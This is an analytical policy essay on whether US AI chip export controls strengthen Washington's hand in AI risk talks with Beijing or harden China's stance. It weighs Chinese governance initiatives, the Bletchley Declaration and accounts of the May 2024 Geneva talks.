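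People disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable on a few benchmarks. Many took this as proof of independent skill because they believed that distilling a model cannot produce a better one. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that Moonshot may have both copied and innovated, and notes that Anthropic has a strong incentive to accuse its rivals. If distillation lets Chinese developers stay a few months behind American companies, having fewer chips may not widen the gap to the 18 months McGuire forecasts. McGuire gives no calculation for that figure.

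The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese companies. McGuire and Anthropic both report that Chinese AI executives name the shortage of computing power as their main constraint and blame the controls for it. Anthropic quotes an executive at a company that runs very large data centres who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". Executives may exaggerate to win easier access to chips or more help from the state, but they also have a reason not to admit weakness to customers and investors.

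But Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. Anthropic itself writes that they lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough computing power. Removing the controls would not change that, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that without them China would have had everything it needed to match or pass the United States. Part of the lead also comes from American companies improving their own models, which chip controls do not speed up. If an American lead does bring Beijing to the table, the controls deserve credit only for the months they add to that lead, and nobody has measured how many they add.

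The effect may also shrink with time. Fudan University reports that Chinese-made AI chips reached 41 per cent of shipments in China in 2025. Ding warns that the controls may speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry that future controls could not reach. He expects AI to take a decade or more to change national power, as electricity did. In that case, losing American influence over China's chip supply would matter more than a short-lived lead. He accepts that AI could be different if it greatly speeds up its own development. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022 and still cannot make enough advanced chips or HBM.

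### Catching up first or accepting rules now

Suppose that the controls do widen the gap. Beijing could respond by seeking rules, or by putting even more effort into catching up. Its choice can be written as a comparison. Beijing gains from accepting a limit on AI when:

value of the agreement > p × value of having caught up + (1 − p) × value of staying behind with no agreement

Here p is Beijing's own estimate of its chance of catching up. McGuire's argument concerns the right-hand side. Tighter controls lower p, and a stronger American arsenal makes staying behind look worse, so continuing the race becomes less attractive.

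A wider lead also lowers what Beijing can expect to get out of an agreement. In McGuire's scenario, Beijing is attracted by a limit on American AI, but a United States that is two years ahead has less need to grant one, and Beijing would have less power to make it keep its word. McGuire accepts that China would have little leverage in such a negotiation, and counts this as an advantage. Whether Beijing's prospects with an agreement fall faster than its prospects without one depends on how much restraint Washington would accept, and Trump's answer in September was very little.

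Chinese views of the Cold War suggest that Beijing would want to catch up before negotiating. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to Soviet decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts raising US–Soviet coordination on nuclear weapons in Beijing, where an unnamed Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One person's remark is weak evidence, but someone who holds this view would expect the weaker side to lose by signing an agreement, and would become more cautious as the American lead grew.

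Beijing does not present itself as the weaker side. *Trump meets Xi*, from the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, said the language of the May summit made Xi look as if he was negotiating from equal strength. Sinocism also expected China to use the calm after the summit to reduce its reliance on the United States, as its new five-year plan sets out. Governments often hide fear behind confident language, so the plan is better evidence than the summit language of how Beijing sees its position.

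There is some evidence that the American lead caused fear in China. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. Five weeks after the announcement, the two governments agreed to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement the turning point for reviving the dialogue.

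These weeks come closest of any in 2026 to the sequence the pressure claim predicts, in which an American advance alarms China and talks follow. But Mythos also alarmed Washington, which had been the more reluctant of the two governments, so the sequence does not show which government's change of mind led to the talks. The one Chinese request that MacCarthy and Schonander record from this period was for the technology, not for rules. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A new American model caused the alarm, at a time when Washington had been loosening the chip controls.

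How far behind China is probably affects its willingness to accept some rules more than others. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists barely hurts Beijing's position in the race, and McGuire agrees that both countries have an interest in it. Bessent's proposed protocol dealt with this. A cap on how powerful models may become would be a large sacrifice for Beijing, because it would keep China in second place. Beijing could therefore accept the talks of 2026 whether it felt far behind, slightly behind or level, so its agreement to hold them is weak evidence about whether pressure works.

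### Triolo's objection

Triolo questions whether a larger American lead would produce better talks. According to Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic's paper does not explain why deeper engagement on safety would survive the diplomatic damage from "sharper competitive denial". He added that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to illicit copying, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

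Part of this objection is to the rhetoric, and Washington could meet it by tightening the controls with less commentary. The people who would have to explain Chinese testing methods to American officials include experts from companies that Anthropic accuses of living off American models. Anthropic's paper also praises their talent, but they would have good reason to doubt that American experts came to learn from them. The other part is to the controls themselves, and a change of tone wouldn't remove it. Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider trading some of them for a safety pact.

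McGuire has replied that even an escalation of the controls would not "preclude" cooperation on AI safety, as MacCarthy and Schonander report. The Woodside and Shenzhen meetings support his view, since both went ahead within weeks of a tightening. But Triolo said only that talks would become harder, and both can be right if the delegations keep meeting but tell each other less.

Both sides of this argument can cite the Geneva talks. China's account of the meeting recorded strong objections to the chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. McGuire takes these objections as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to get chips. By Triolo's reasoning, they are to be expected when one government asks another for technical cooperation while cutting off its chip supply. Deciding between these readings would take evidence of what the Chinese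 delegation would have discussed if Washington had lifted the controls.

McGuire could also answer, more bluntly, that making the talks harder does little harm if Beijing is not negotiating in good faith. MacCarthy and Schonander, who write for Brookings, would disagree, because they see value in something much more modest than the agreement McGuire wants. They propose regular exchanges in which experts compare how they test models and reduce risks, with neither government making its actions depend on the other's. These exchanges don't require leverage, so a larger American lead would not help them. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave chip controls to other channels, and they warn against using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

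Ding says that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip verification becomes useful. With this method, AI chips could carry features that let outsiders check how their owners use them. Ding does not explain why controls would have this effect, but a likely reason is that Washington could require such features in American chips and not in Huawei's, so the method could cover less of China's computing if China used fewer American chips. This problem would outlast any bad feeling over the controls. McGuire relies on superior American models to detect cheating, but he also writes that any agreement Beijing accepted now would be impossible to verify.

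## How Beijing reads American safety proposals made under chip controls

On-chip verification could help check compliance with a safety agreement, but it could also help Washington enforce its export controls. The claim that chip controls hardened Beijing's position rests on this kind of dual use. When one government withholds a technology from another, its safety proposals look like another way to hold that country back, and leaders who accept them lose standing at home and abroad.

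### Why an embargo makes safety proposals harder to accept

If Washington proposed that both countries stop training models above a certain size until they knew how to test them, its motive could be fear of accidents, or it could be a wish to stay ahead, since the pause would keep China in second place. Beijing cannot observe the motive, so it has to infer it from what else Washington does. Chip controls are the obvious evidence, and in December 2024 BIS itself named slowing China's advanced AI as one of their aims.

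Beijing gains from a limit when the agreement is worth more to it than its prospects without one. Its doubts about American motives affect the first of these values:

value of the agreement = q × value if Washington wants safety + (1 − q) × value if Washington wants to hold China back

McGuire expects tighter chip controls to reduce Beijing's chance of catching up, which makes refusing an American safety proposal less attractive. According to the claim that the controls harden Beijing's position, they also make Beijing think Washington is less likely to be sincere, which makes accepting less attractive.

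Chip controls could make Beijing more willing to negotiate by weakening its position, or less willing by reducing its trust in Washington. Some invented numbers show how these effects compete. Say that catching up is worth 100 to Beijing and staying behind with no agreement is worth 0. An agreement is worth 70 if Washington is sincere and 10 if it is not. Beijing starts with a 50 per cent chance of catching up and puts the probability that Washington is sincere, q, at 80 per cent, so accepting is worth 58 and refusing is worth 50. A new round of controls then cuts its chance of catching up to 40 per cent. Accepting is still better if q stays above 50 per cent. If the same round pushes q below that, Beijing refuses, even though its position is weaker.

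Beijing's doubts about Washington's motives matter much less when an agreement demands little. A declaration without obligations is worth about the same to Beijing whatever those motives are, so the claim that chip controls hardened its position mainly concerns agreements with real limits.

According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an essay from the months after the Geneva talks, many Chinese experts on AI governance thought the American negotiating strategy was disingenuous or a ploy to lock China into second place. The dangers of AI seemed abstract or distant to them, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. The essay doesn't name these experts or describe the views of the officials who make the decisions. It is still the most direct account of the suspicion that must exist if chip controls hardened Beijing's position.

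A Chinese official who recommended an American safety rule would have to defend it at home, where he would be asking for restraint from companies that American rules already restrain. He would also be conceding ground to Washington on a subject that, according to Project Syndicate, the Communist Party leadership insists on leading. Chinese leaders also tell developing countries that no single country should decide who gets advanced AI, and they would find that harder to say after signing rules that Washington had drafted.

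### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on the morning of 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme. It was still 17 October in Washington, where BIS had just published its second round of chip controls.

In the passage of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) that bears on chips, China claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

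China does not name the United States in these sentences, but "unilateral coercive measures" is its usual term for sanctions that a country imposes without UN approval, and the chip controls are an obvious target. "Exclusive groups" is vaguer. It could mean the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricting chipmaking tools in parallel, or rich democracies writing AI standards together.

The next passage is about safety, and most of it would have been acceptable in Washington. China proposes to test AI systems according to their level of risk, make them traceable, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Elsewhere in the document, it asks countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and asks major powers especially to be prudent with military AI. China complains about access to technology, but does not object to safety rules as a disguised form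 of containment.

The Initiative almost certainly wasn't a reply to BIS, despite its timing. China had scheduled the forum long before, and a government doesn't draft a position on privacy, ethics, military use and the UN overnight. The complaint about supply chains could well be a response to the first round of controls a year earlier. The Foreign Ministry also grouped the Initiative with Xi's earlier global initiatives on development, security and civilisation. China would probably have published something like it without any chip controls, though perhaps without the sentence on coercive measures.

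The ministry also did not stress that sentence in its press summary. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists the objection to exclusive groups among the core points but omits coercive measures. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records that China's ambassador sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General five days later.

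### The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China published a second set of proposals, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi opened the 2026 conference himself, and his speech again combined safety with a complaint about restrictions (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). If tighter controls harden Beijing's language, the change should be visible in the three texts.

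| | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent changes in chip controls | Tightened the day before | Tightened in December 2024 and in January and April 2025; worldwide scheme dropped in May | Loosened for some chips in January |
| China's complaint | Exclusive groups, monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | None; a request to "reduce and remove technology barriers" | "Overstretching the national security concept" in AI |
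| Control of AI | AI should stay under human control | AI should be safe and controllable | AI should stay under human control, with measures to "forestall loss of control" |
| Role of the UN | A place to discuss a new institution for governing AI | "Main channel" | "Important role" |

China's language did not harden as the US tightened its controls or soften as it loosened them. China used its mildest wording in 2025, after the US had tightened the controls several times, and Xi returned to a sharper complaint in 2026, six months after the US had loosened them. The type of document partly explains this. The Action Plan asked governments and companies everywhere to build data centres, share data and agree on standards, and a quarrel with Washington would have put some of them off. The three texts slightly support the separation claim.

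Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's remark on loss of control was his first known reference to it as a risk of AI specifically. She doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the term, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology.

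Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the change to China's progress. She wrote that officials treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as Chinese models approached the frontier. If she is right, slowing China down delays its interest in safety. That would make Beijing less willing to negotiate because the danger seems distant, even if it did not suspect American motives.

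At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) headquartered in Shanghai (Geopolitechs, 2025). A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, and most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026).

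WAICO's announced work is mostly development aid for AI. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the conference's closing document, gives WAICO's purpose as helping poorer countries build, use and govern AI, and its principles as sovereignty, equality and consultation. These principles do not limit what a member may build. Membership is open to every country.

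Some people see the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as an answer to the chip controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents Chinese commentary that contrasts two paths for governing AI, an open one through WAICO and an American one built on export controls. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote for DigiChina that WAICO is a bid to compete with Washington and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month.

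Beijing has not used WAICO as a substitute for AI risk talks, as it could if it had given up on Washington. Two months after the signing, the Foreign Ministry announced the regular dialogue with the United States.

### The United Nations and the right to develop

Beijing's preference for the UN came up directly with the Americans. At Geneva in May 2024 the Chinese delegation called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, as Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported from the Foreign Ministry's account. (*Global Times* is a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's press group.)

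Washington cannot set the agenda at the UN by choosing whom to invite, and most member governments share China's stated goals for AI. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A Chinese proposal that joins safety to equal access to technology can therefore expect majority support among governments, but in talks with only American officials it looks like an attempt to discuss export controls.

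Proposing to work through the UN can also be a polite way to avoid an agreement, especially since American policy changed. In 2024 both governments were working through the UN, and the Biden administration led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on safe AI. The Trump administration sent a White House adviser to the July 2026 dialogue but kept its participation at working level. At a summit in Delhi earlier that year, the head of the American delegation said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. If Beijing had insisted on only the UN in 2026, it would in effect have refused to negotiate with Washington, but it also agreed to bilateral talks.

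Beijing is firmer about its right to develop. In a 2024 declaration in Shanghai, the Foreign Ministry asserted the "right of all countries to independent development" of AI, and in Lima that November, Xi told Biden that China's right to development was a red line. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, used similar language when it asked China and the United States to respect each other's "sovereignty and development path" while cooperating on talent, infrastructure and open-source AI. It recommended regular dialogues on AI safety without repeating that condition.

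Taken literally, this red line rules out a cap on the size of Chinese models, or a rule that only countries approved by Washington may train the largest ones. It allows agreements to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, warn of accidents, or act against terrorists who misuse AI. On the five-step scale, Beijing could therefore accept norms and a standing channel without giving way on development. Whether it could accept a checkable limit would depend on what was limited.

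### What Chinese scholars object to

Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US" for assessing risks, reviewing technology or enforcing compliance. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* translates the passage. Cai proposes instead that the two countries exchange methods for testing models and reports of safety incidents, with each supplying what it asks of the other. She also wants AI security limited to a few serious risks, so that it does not become a reason to restrict ordinary AI products, open-source models or scientific contacts.

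Cai expects little relief from changes of government in Washington. In Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (August 2026), she described three administrations that used different methods but all treated China as the main competitor in AI. She did not see Trump's withdrawal of some of Biden's AI orders as a relaxation. If officials think as she does, loosening a control would barely raise Beijing's estimate of American sincerity. The hardening claim could then be right about the effect of tightening controls and still fail its own test when controls loosen, because trust would return more slowly than it was lost.

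In the same interview she proposed common tests for whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to produce, a system for reporting accidents, and a shared understanding that neither side will use AI to attack hospitals or power grids. None of this would require either side to open its most sensitive technology, and she thought cooperation on advanced chips was unlikely soon. She wants the controls lifted but does not make that a condition for talks.

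Chinese scholars who commented on the Geneva talks in state media made the same argument more harshly. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University told Global Times that Washington tends to weaponise AI to keep its advantage, and that China protested at the meeting because it wanted stable relations. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences saw no prospect of American hardliners changing their minds, but said that China still hoped to cooperate. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) welcomed the new channel, but said that American containment had made the dialogue more difficult (Xu and Yang 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*, in the state newspaper *China Daily*).

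Two of Zhu's colleagues have made more specific proposals for the talks. Sun Chenghao would build on the Lima norm by bringing in other nuclear powers and agreeing detailed red lines, because he thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, asks both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. BIS imposed new restrictions on 16 November 2026, but Xi still met Trump three days later.

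Xiao also criticises her own side, writing that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of it. If Beijing fears rules written in Washington, it has a strong reason to bring its own draft. Its failure to publish one could mean that it has little interest in bilateral rules, or only that it keeps its proposals private.

American officials sometimes confirm the suspicion. Bessent described the planned AI protocol as protection against criminals and terrorists. Fudan University researchers noticed that he also said, in an interview reported by Reuters, that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The researchers took this as a bid to write the world's rules. They called the chip question the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity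 in the AI dialogue. They also reported that Beijing could see buying Nvidia's H200 chips on condition of American testing as accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain.

All of these scholars object to some of the terms of the talks, but none objects to holding them. This is weaker evidence against hardening than it seems, because Beijing had already agreed to talk when most of them wrote, and Project Syndicate reports that few people in China now dare to contradict national policy. Scholars who publish in English and meet Americans at conferences are also likely to favour dialogue, while opponents in the army or the security services would have little reason to publish.

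Beijing's suspicion may also have causes other than the chip controls. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (May 2026) treated Chinese proposals with much the same suspicion that Beijing's experts show toward American ones, although China was not withholding AI chips from the United States. Rival powers may distrust each other's rules in any case, in which case lifting the controls would remove one grievance but leave most of the distrust.

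### China signs at Bletchley

The first international AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the chip controls and China announced its Initiative. If Beijing reacted to embargoes by refusing safety proposals, it could easily have done so here, since the host was a close American ally. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. A photograph in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) shows Raimondo, whose department had issued the new rule, listening to him speak.

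China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), whose signatories affirm that AI should be designed, developed, deployed and used in a way that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that more than 25 countries signed, and that China agreed to manage the risks of AI together with the United States and the European Union.

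Wu's speech took its language from the Initiative. He told the summit that countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, and asked them to share AI knowledge and open the technology to the public, according to Reuters. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say. China signed the summit's declaration despite the grievance behind this language.

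Bletchley also helps to explain what Beijing means by an exclusive group. The summit was invitation-only, took place outside the UN, and included far fewer countries than the General Assembly. Beijing accepted it because China had a seat and a say in the text. Beijing seems to object mainly to small groups that leave China out, so it probably prefers the UN but doesn't require it.

A defender of the hardening claim can reply that signing the Declaration required no concessions from Beijing. It set no limit on any country's models and gave nobody the right to inspect them. Even a deeply suspicious government would have signed, because staying away would have let others write the first international statement on AI safety without it. This reply is sound, but anyone who makes it must accept that embargoes do not make Beijing refuse agreements that require little of it, and nearly everything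 the two governments have agreed on AI risk so far has required little of either.

A narrower version of the claim that chip controls hardened Beijing's position remains. It holds that, under the controls, Beijing will discuss risks and sign general norms, even at meetings that Washington or its allies arrange, and will use them to demand equal access to technology. But it will refuse obligations that Washington drafts alone and that affect what Chinese companies may build. The evidence for the first part is good. The evidence for the second is Cai's warning and Xi's red line, but there is no known case in which Washington offered a binding and reciprocal limit on AI and Beijing turned it down because of chips.

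## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the missing second round

China signed the Bletchley Declaration with more than 25 other governments in November 2023. On 14 May 2024, its officials held bilateral talks with US officials in Geneva on the risks of AI, while Washington was withholding the advanced chips used to develop it. The two governments did not hold another such meeting in 2024 or 2025.

### From Woodside to Geneva

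Biden and Xi agreed to the talks when they met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, a month after the second round of chip controls. *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (Chalfant, 2023) reported that AI was one of three agreements that day, along with steps against fentanyl and a return to regular contact between the two militaries.

The two governments described the AI agreement differently from the start. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, the White House said the leaders saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks, while the Chinese statement was vaguer. Xinhua's short report, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), mentioned neither risk nor safety. A Chinese official working from that version could have gone to Geneva expecting to discuss AI in general, including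 who may buy AI chips.

It is unclear which side first proposed the talks, but Sullivan's recollection in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) suggests that the Americans did. He believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced in principle that AI required some cooperation and had "authorized" the effort, but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours".

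The other Woodside agreements moved faster than the one on AI. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), the two countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December and lower-ranking officers met in January. Officials working on AI were still discussing an agenda. Sullivan and Wang settled on a spring date for the AI talks when they met in Bangkok in January 2024, NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024) reported.

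According to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, Sullivan also said that more export restrictions were coming, perhaps in the autumn, because "our controls have to evolve". Beijing went ahead with the talks anyway, which weakens the crudest form of the hardening claim, that China cancels meetings whenever new controls are threatened. Beijing's decision doesn't help to choose between pressure and separation.

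On the Friday before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they planned to discuss topics including how each side defines "risk" and "safety", but they ruled out joint research and any bargaining over technology protection. One official quoted by Han said the talks were partly meant to make American ideas on safe AI more credible to other countries, which would see Washington engaging seriously with China. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar, told Han that Beijing had similar motives and wanted to gain insight and influence and to look like a responsible power. Either government could have had these motives without a shortage of chips.

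An American official quoted by Radio Free Asia said that China was deploying AI in its military and security services in ways that harmed American security, that the United States had taken "targeted actions to address those risks", and that the delegation would raise its concerns again. Those actions almost certainly included the chip controls. So the Americans intended to discuss the reason for the controls but not the controls themselves. It is hard to see how the Chinese side could have answered without bringing them up.

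### Who sat at the table

Watson and the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated, agree on which agencies attended.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
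| Other participants | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department | Officials from the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the internet regulator, the ministry in charge of industry and IT, and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |

No minister attended. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the participants mid-level officials.

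The Commerce Department may have attended for either of two reasons. It runs the chip controls through BIS, but in 2024 it also housed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre for testing advanced models. The readouts do not show which part of the department sent people. The Americans could have regarded them as testing experts, while the Chinese could have seen them as representatives of the department restricting their country's access to chips and wondered why they should not discuss the controls with them.

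Geopolitechs pointed out at the time that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles China's negotiations on global AI governance, but the department for relations with the United States led the Chinese side in Geneva. The newsletter concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of managing its relationship with Washington, as it had with climate talks. Alternatively, the department may have led simply because it had prepared the summit with the American president that produced the talks.

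In their Brookings article two years later, MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the poor result to a mismatch between the delegations. They say Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion "veered into political and trade concerns". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives nearly the same account and adds that the Chinese officials wanted the export controls lifted.

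The lists of agencies only partly support the Brookings account. China also sent its science ministry and two bodies that regulate the internet and the technology industry, while Chhabra and Center held national security and diplomatic posts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* contradicts Brookings, finding that both governments still lacked institutions with technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva". The readouts name only the leaders, so they don't show how many people on either side had ever tested a model. But it is probably too simple to describe the talks as American engineers facing Chinese diplomats.

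The Brookings article also differs from the readouts on the meeting's main subject. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary mentions. Military uses may well have come up, because American officials had said beforehand that delegates would discuss them, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). But the same officials said the emphasis would be on advanced systems, and American participants mostly remember an argument about those.

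### What each government published

The White House published its readout on 15 May. China's came out on the social media account of Yang Tao's department.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of the technology, global governance, and other issues |
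| Purpose of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries, with systems that are "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Technology that is people-centred, "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Who makes the rules | A "global consensus" | A widely accepted framework, with the UN as the main channel |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
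| What both sides accept | No joint position reported | AI brings opportunities and risks; both will carry out what the presidents agreed |
| What comes next | Washington affirms the need to keep lines of communication open | No further meeting announced |

The shared language does not bind either government. Both want AI to be safe and to help development, and two months earlier both had backed a UN resolution supporting those aims.

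Only the Chinese readout reports a joint view, that AI poses risks as well as offering opportunities. This counts slightly in Beijing's favour, since it chose to put its officials on record as agreeing with the Americans, though the statement doesn't name any risk.

English versions of the Chinese readout say the two sides discussed other issues "of mutual concern", but the Chinese phrase means issues of concern to *each* side. The Chinese wording allowed Beijing to record that it had raised the controls without claiming that Washington had agreed to discuss them.

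The two complaints are equally vague. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant, and Geopolitechs guessed at surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese readout doesn't mention chips. RSIS thinks its complaint "clearly" refers to the Commerce Department's export controls. That is the natural reading, but Beijing had other restrictions to complain about. Biden had signed an order in August 2023 limiting American investment in Chinese AI, and Global Times cited a May 2024 Reuters report that Washington was also planning to restrict the most advanced AI models.

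In the Chinese readout, the complaint takes up one sentence, after a longer passage on safety and the UN. The readout describes the talks as mainly a discussion of AI risk, but people who were in the room remember them differently.

### How a grievance takes over an agenda

A complaint about the chip controls can crowd out other topics at a meeting, even a polite one, simply by using up time. The Americans in Geneva had no authority to change the controls, so they could only answer that the subject was closed, however long the discussion lasted. A complaint can also affect a meeting before it starts. If Beijing thinks the controls are the main issue, it puts officials who handle relations with Washington in charge. They know the controls better than they know how AI models fail, so the conversation drifts back to the controls.

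Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" view any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". If they expect a trap, even a proposal to compare safety tests can look like a way to find out how good Chinese models are.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Speaking under his own name in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said that the Americans had taken the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He found his counterparts professional and courteous, but thought they had chosen not to take the risk seriously.

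A month after the meeting, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the Chinese representatives had tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology and had proposed joint research and development on AI. Washington had publicly excluded both four days before the talks, so each side came to Geneva mainly to discuss something the other didn't want to discuss.

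These accounts agree with one another and make it likely that the controls took up much of the meeting, but they have weaknesses. Most come from 2026, when former officials were warning the Trump administration what to expect from new talks, and a story about an unserious Chinese delegation suited that purpose. The named witnesses are all American, and neither Chhabra nor any Chinese participant seems to have given a comparable account in public. Nobody has published an agenda or a record of how long each subject took, so it is unclear how soon "quickly" was.

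A harder problem for the hardening claim is that the Chinese side had a second reason to be uninterested, unrelated to chips. Sullivan said that Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at any mental task, so they regarded loss of control as "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how China was using AI. Chinese specialists also doubted that the United States was in a position to lecture. Geopolitechs reported that some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, since its companies had to pass safety evaluations and label AI output, while the United States relied largely on voluntary promises and an executive order that might not outlast the election. American officials had planned to present those voluntary promises, among other things, in Geneva, according to *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*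 (Keaten, 2024).

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the talks, does not believe that the Chinese were as uninterested as they seemed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had not fallen behind by choice. If he is right, the delegation's indifference in Geneva was partly a pose, and it may have been bargaining for more in return for its cooperation rather than refusing to cooperate.

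In the week before Geneva, American and Chinese officials met on climate change and committed to continue "technical and policy exchanges", the website Tech Diplomacy reported. The AI talks ended without such a joint commitment. Bad relations alone cannot explain this, because relations were equally bad for both meetings. The chip controls could explain the difference, since they affect AI directly. But officials had also been meeting on climate for years, and Geneva was their first meeting on AI.

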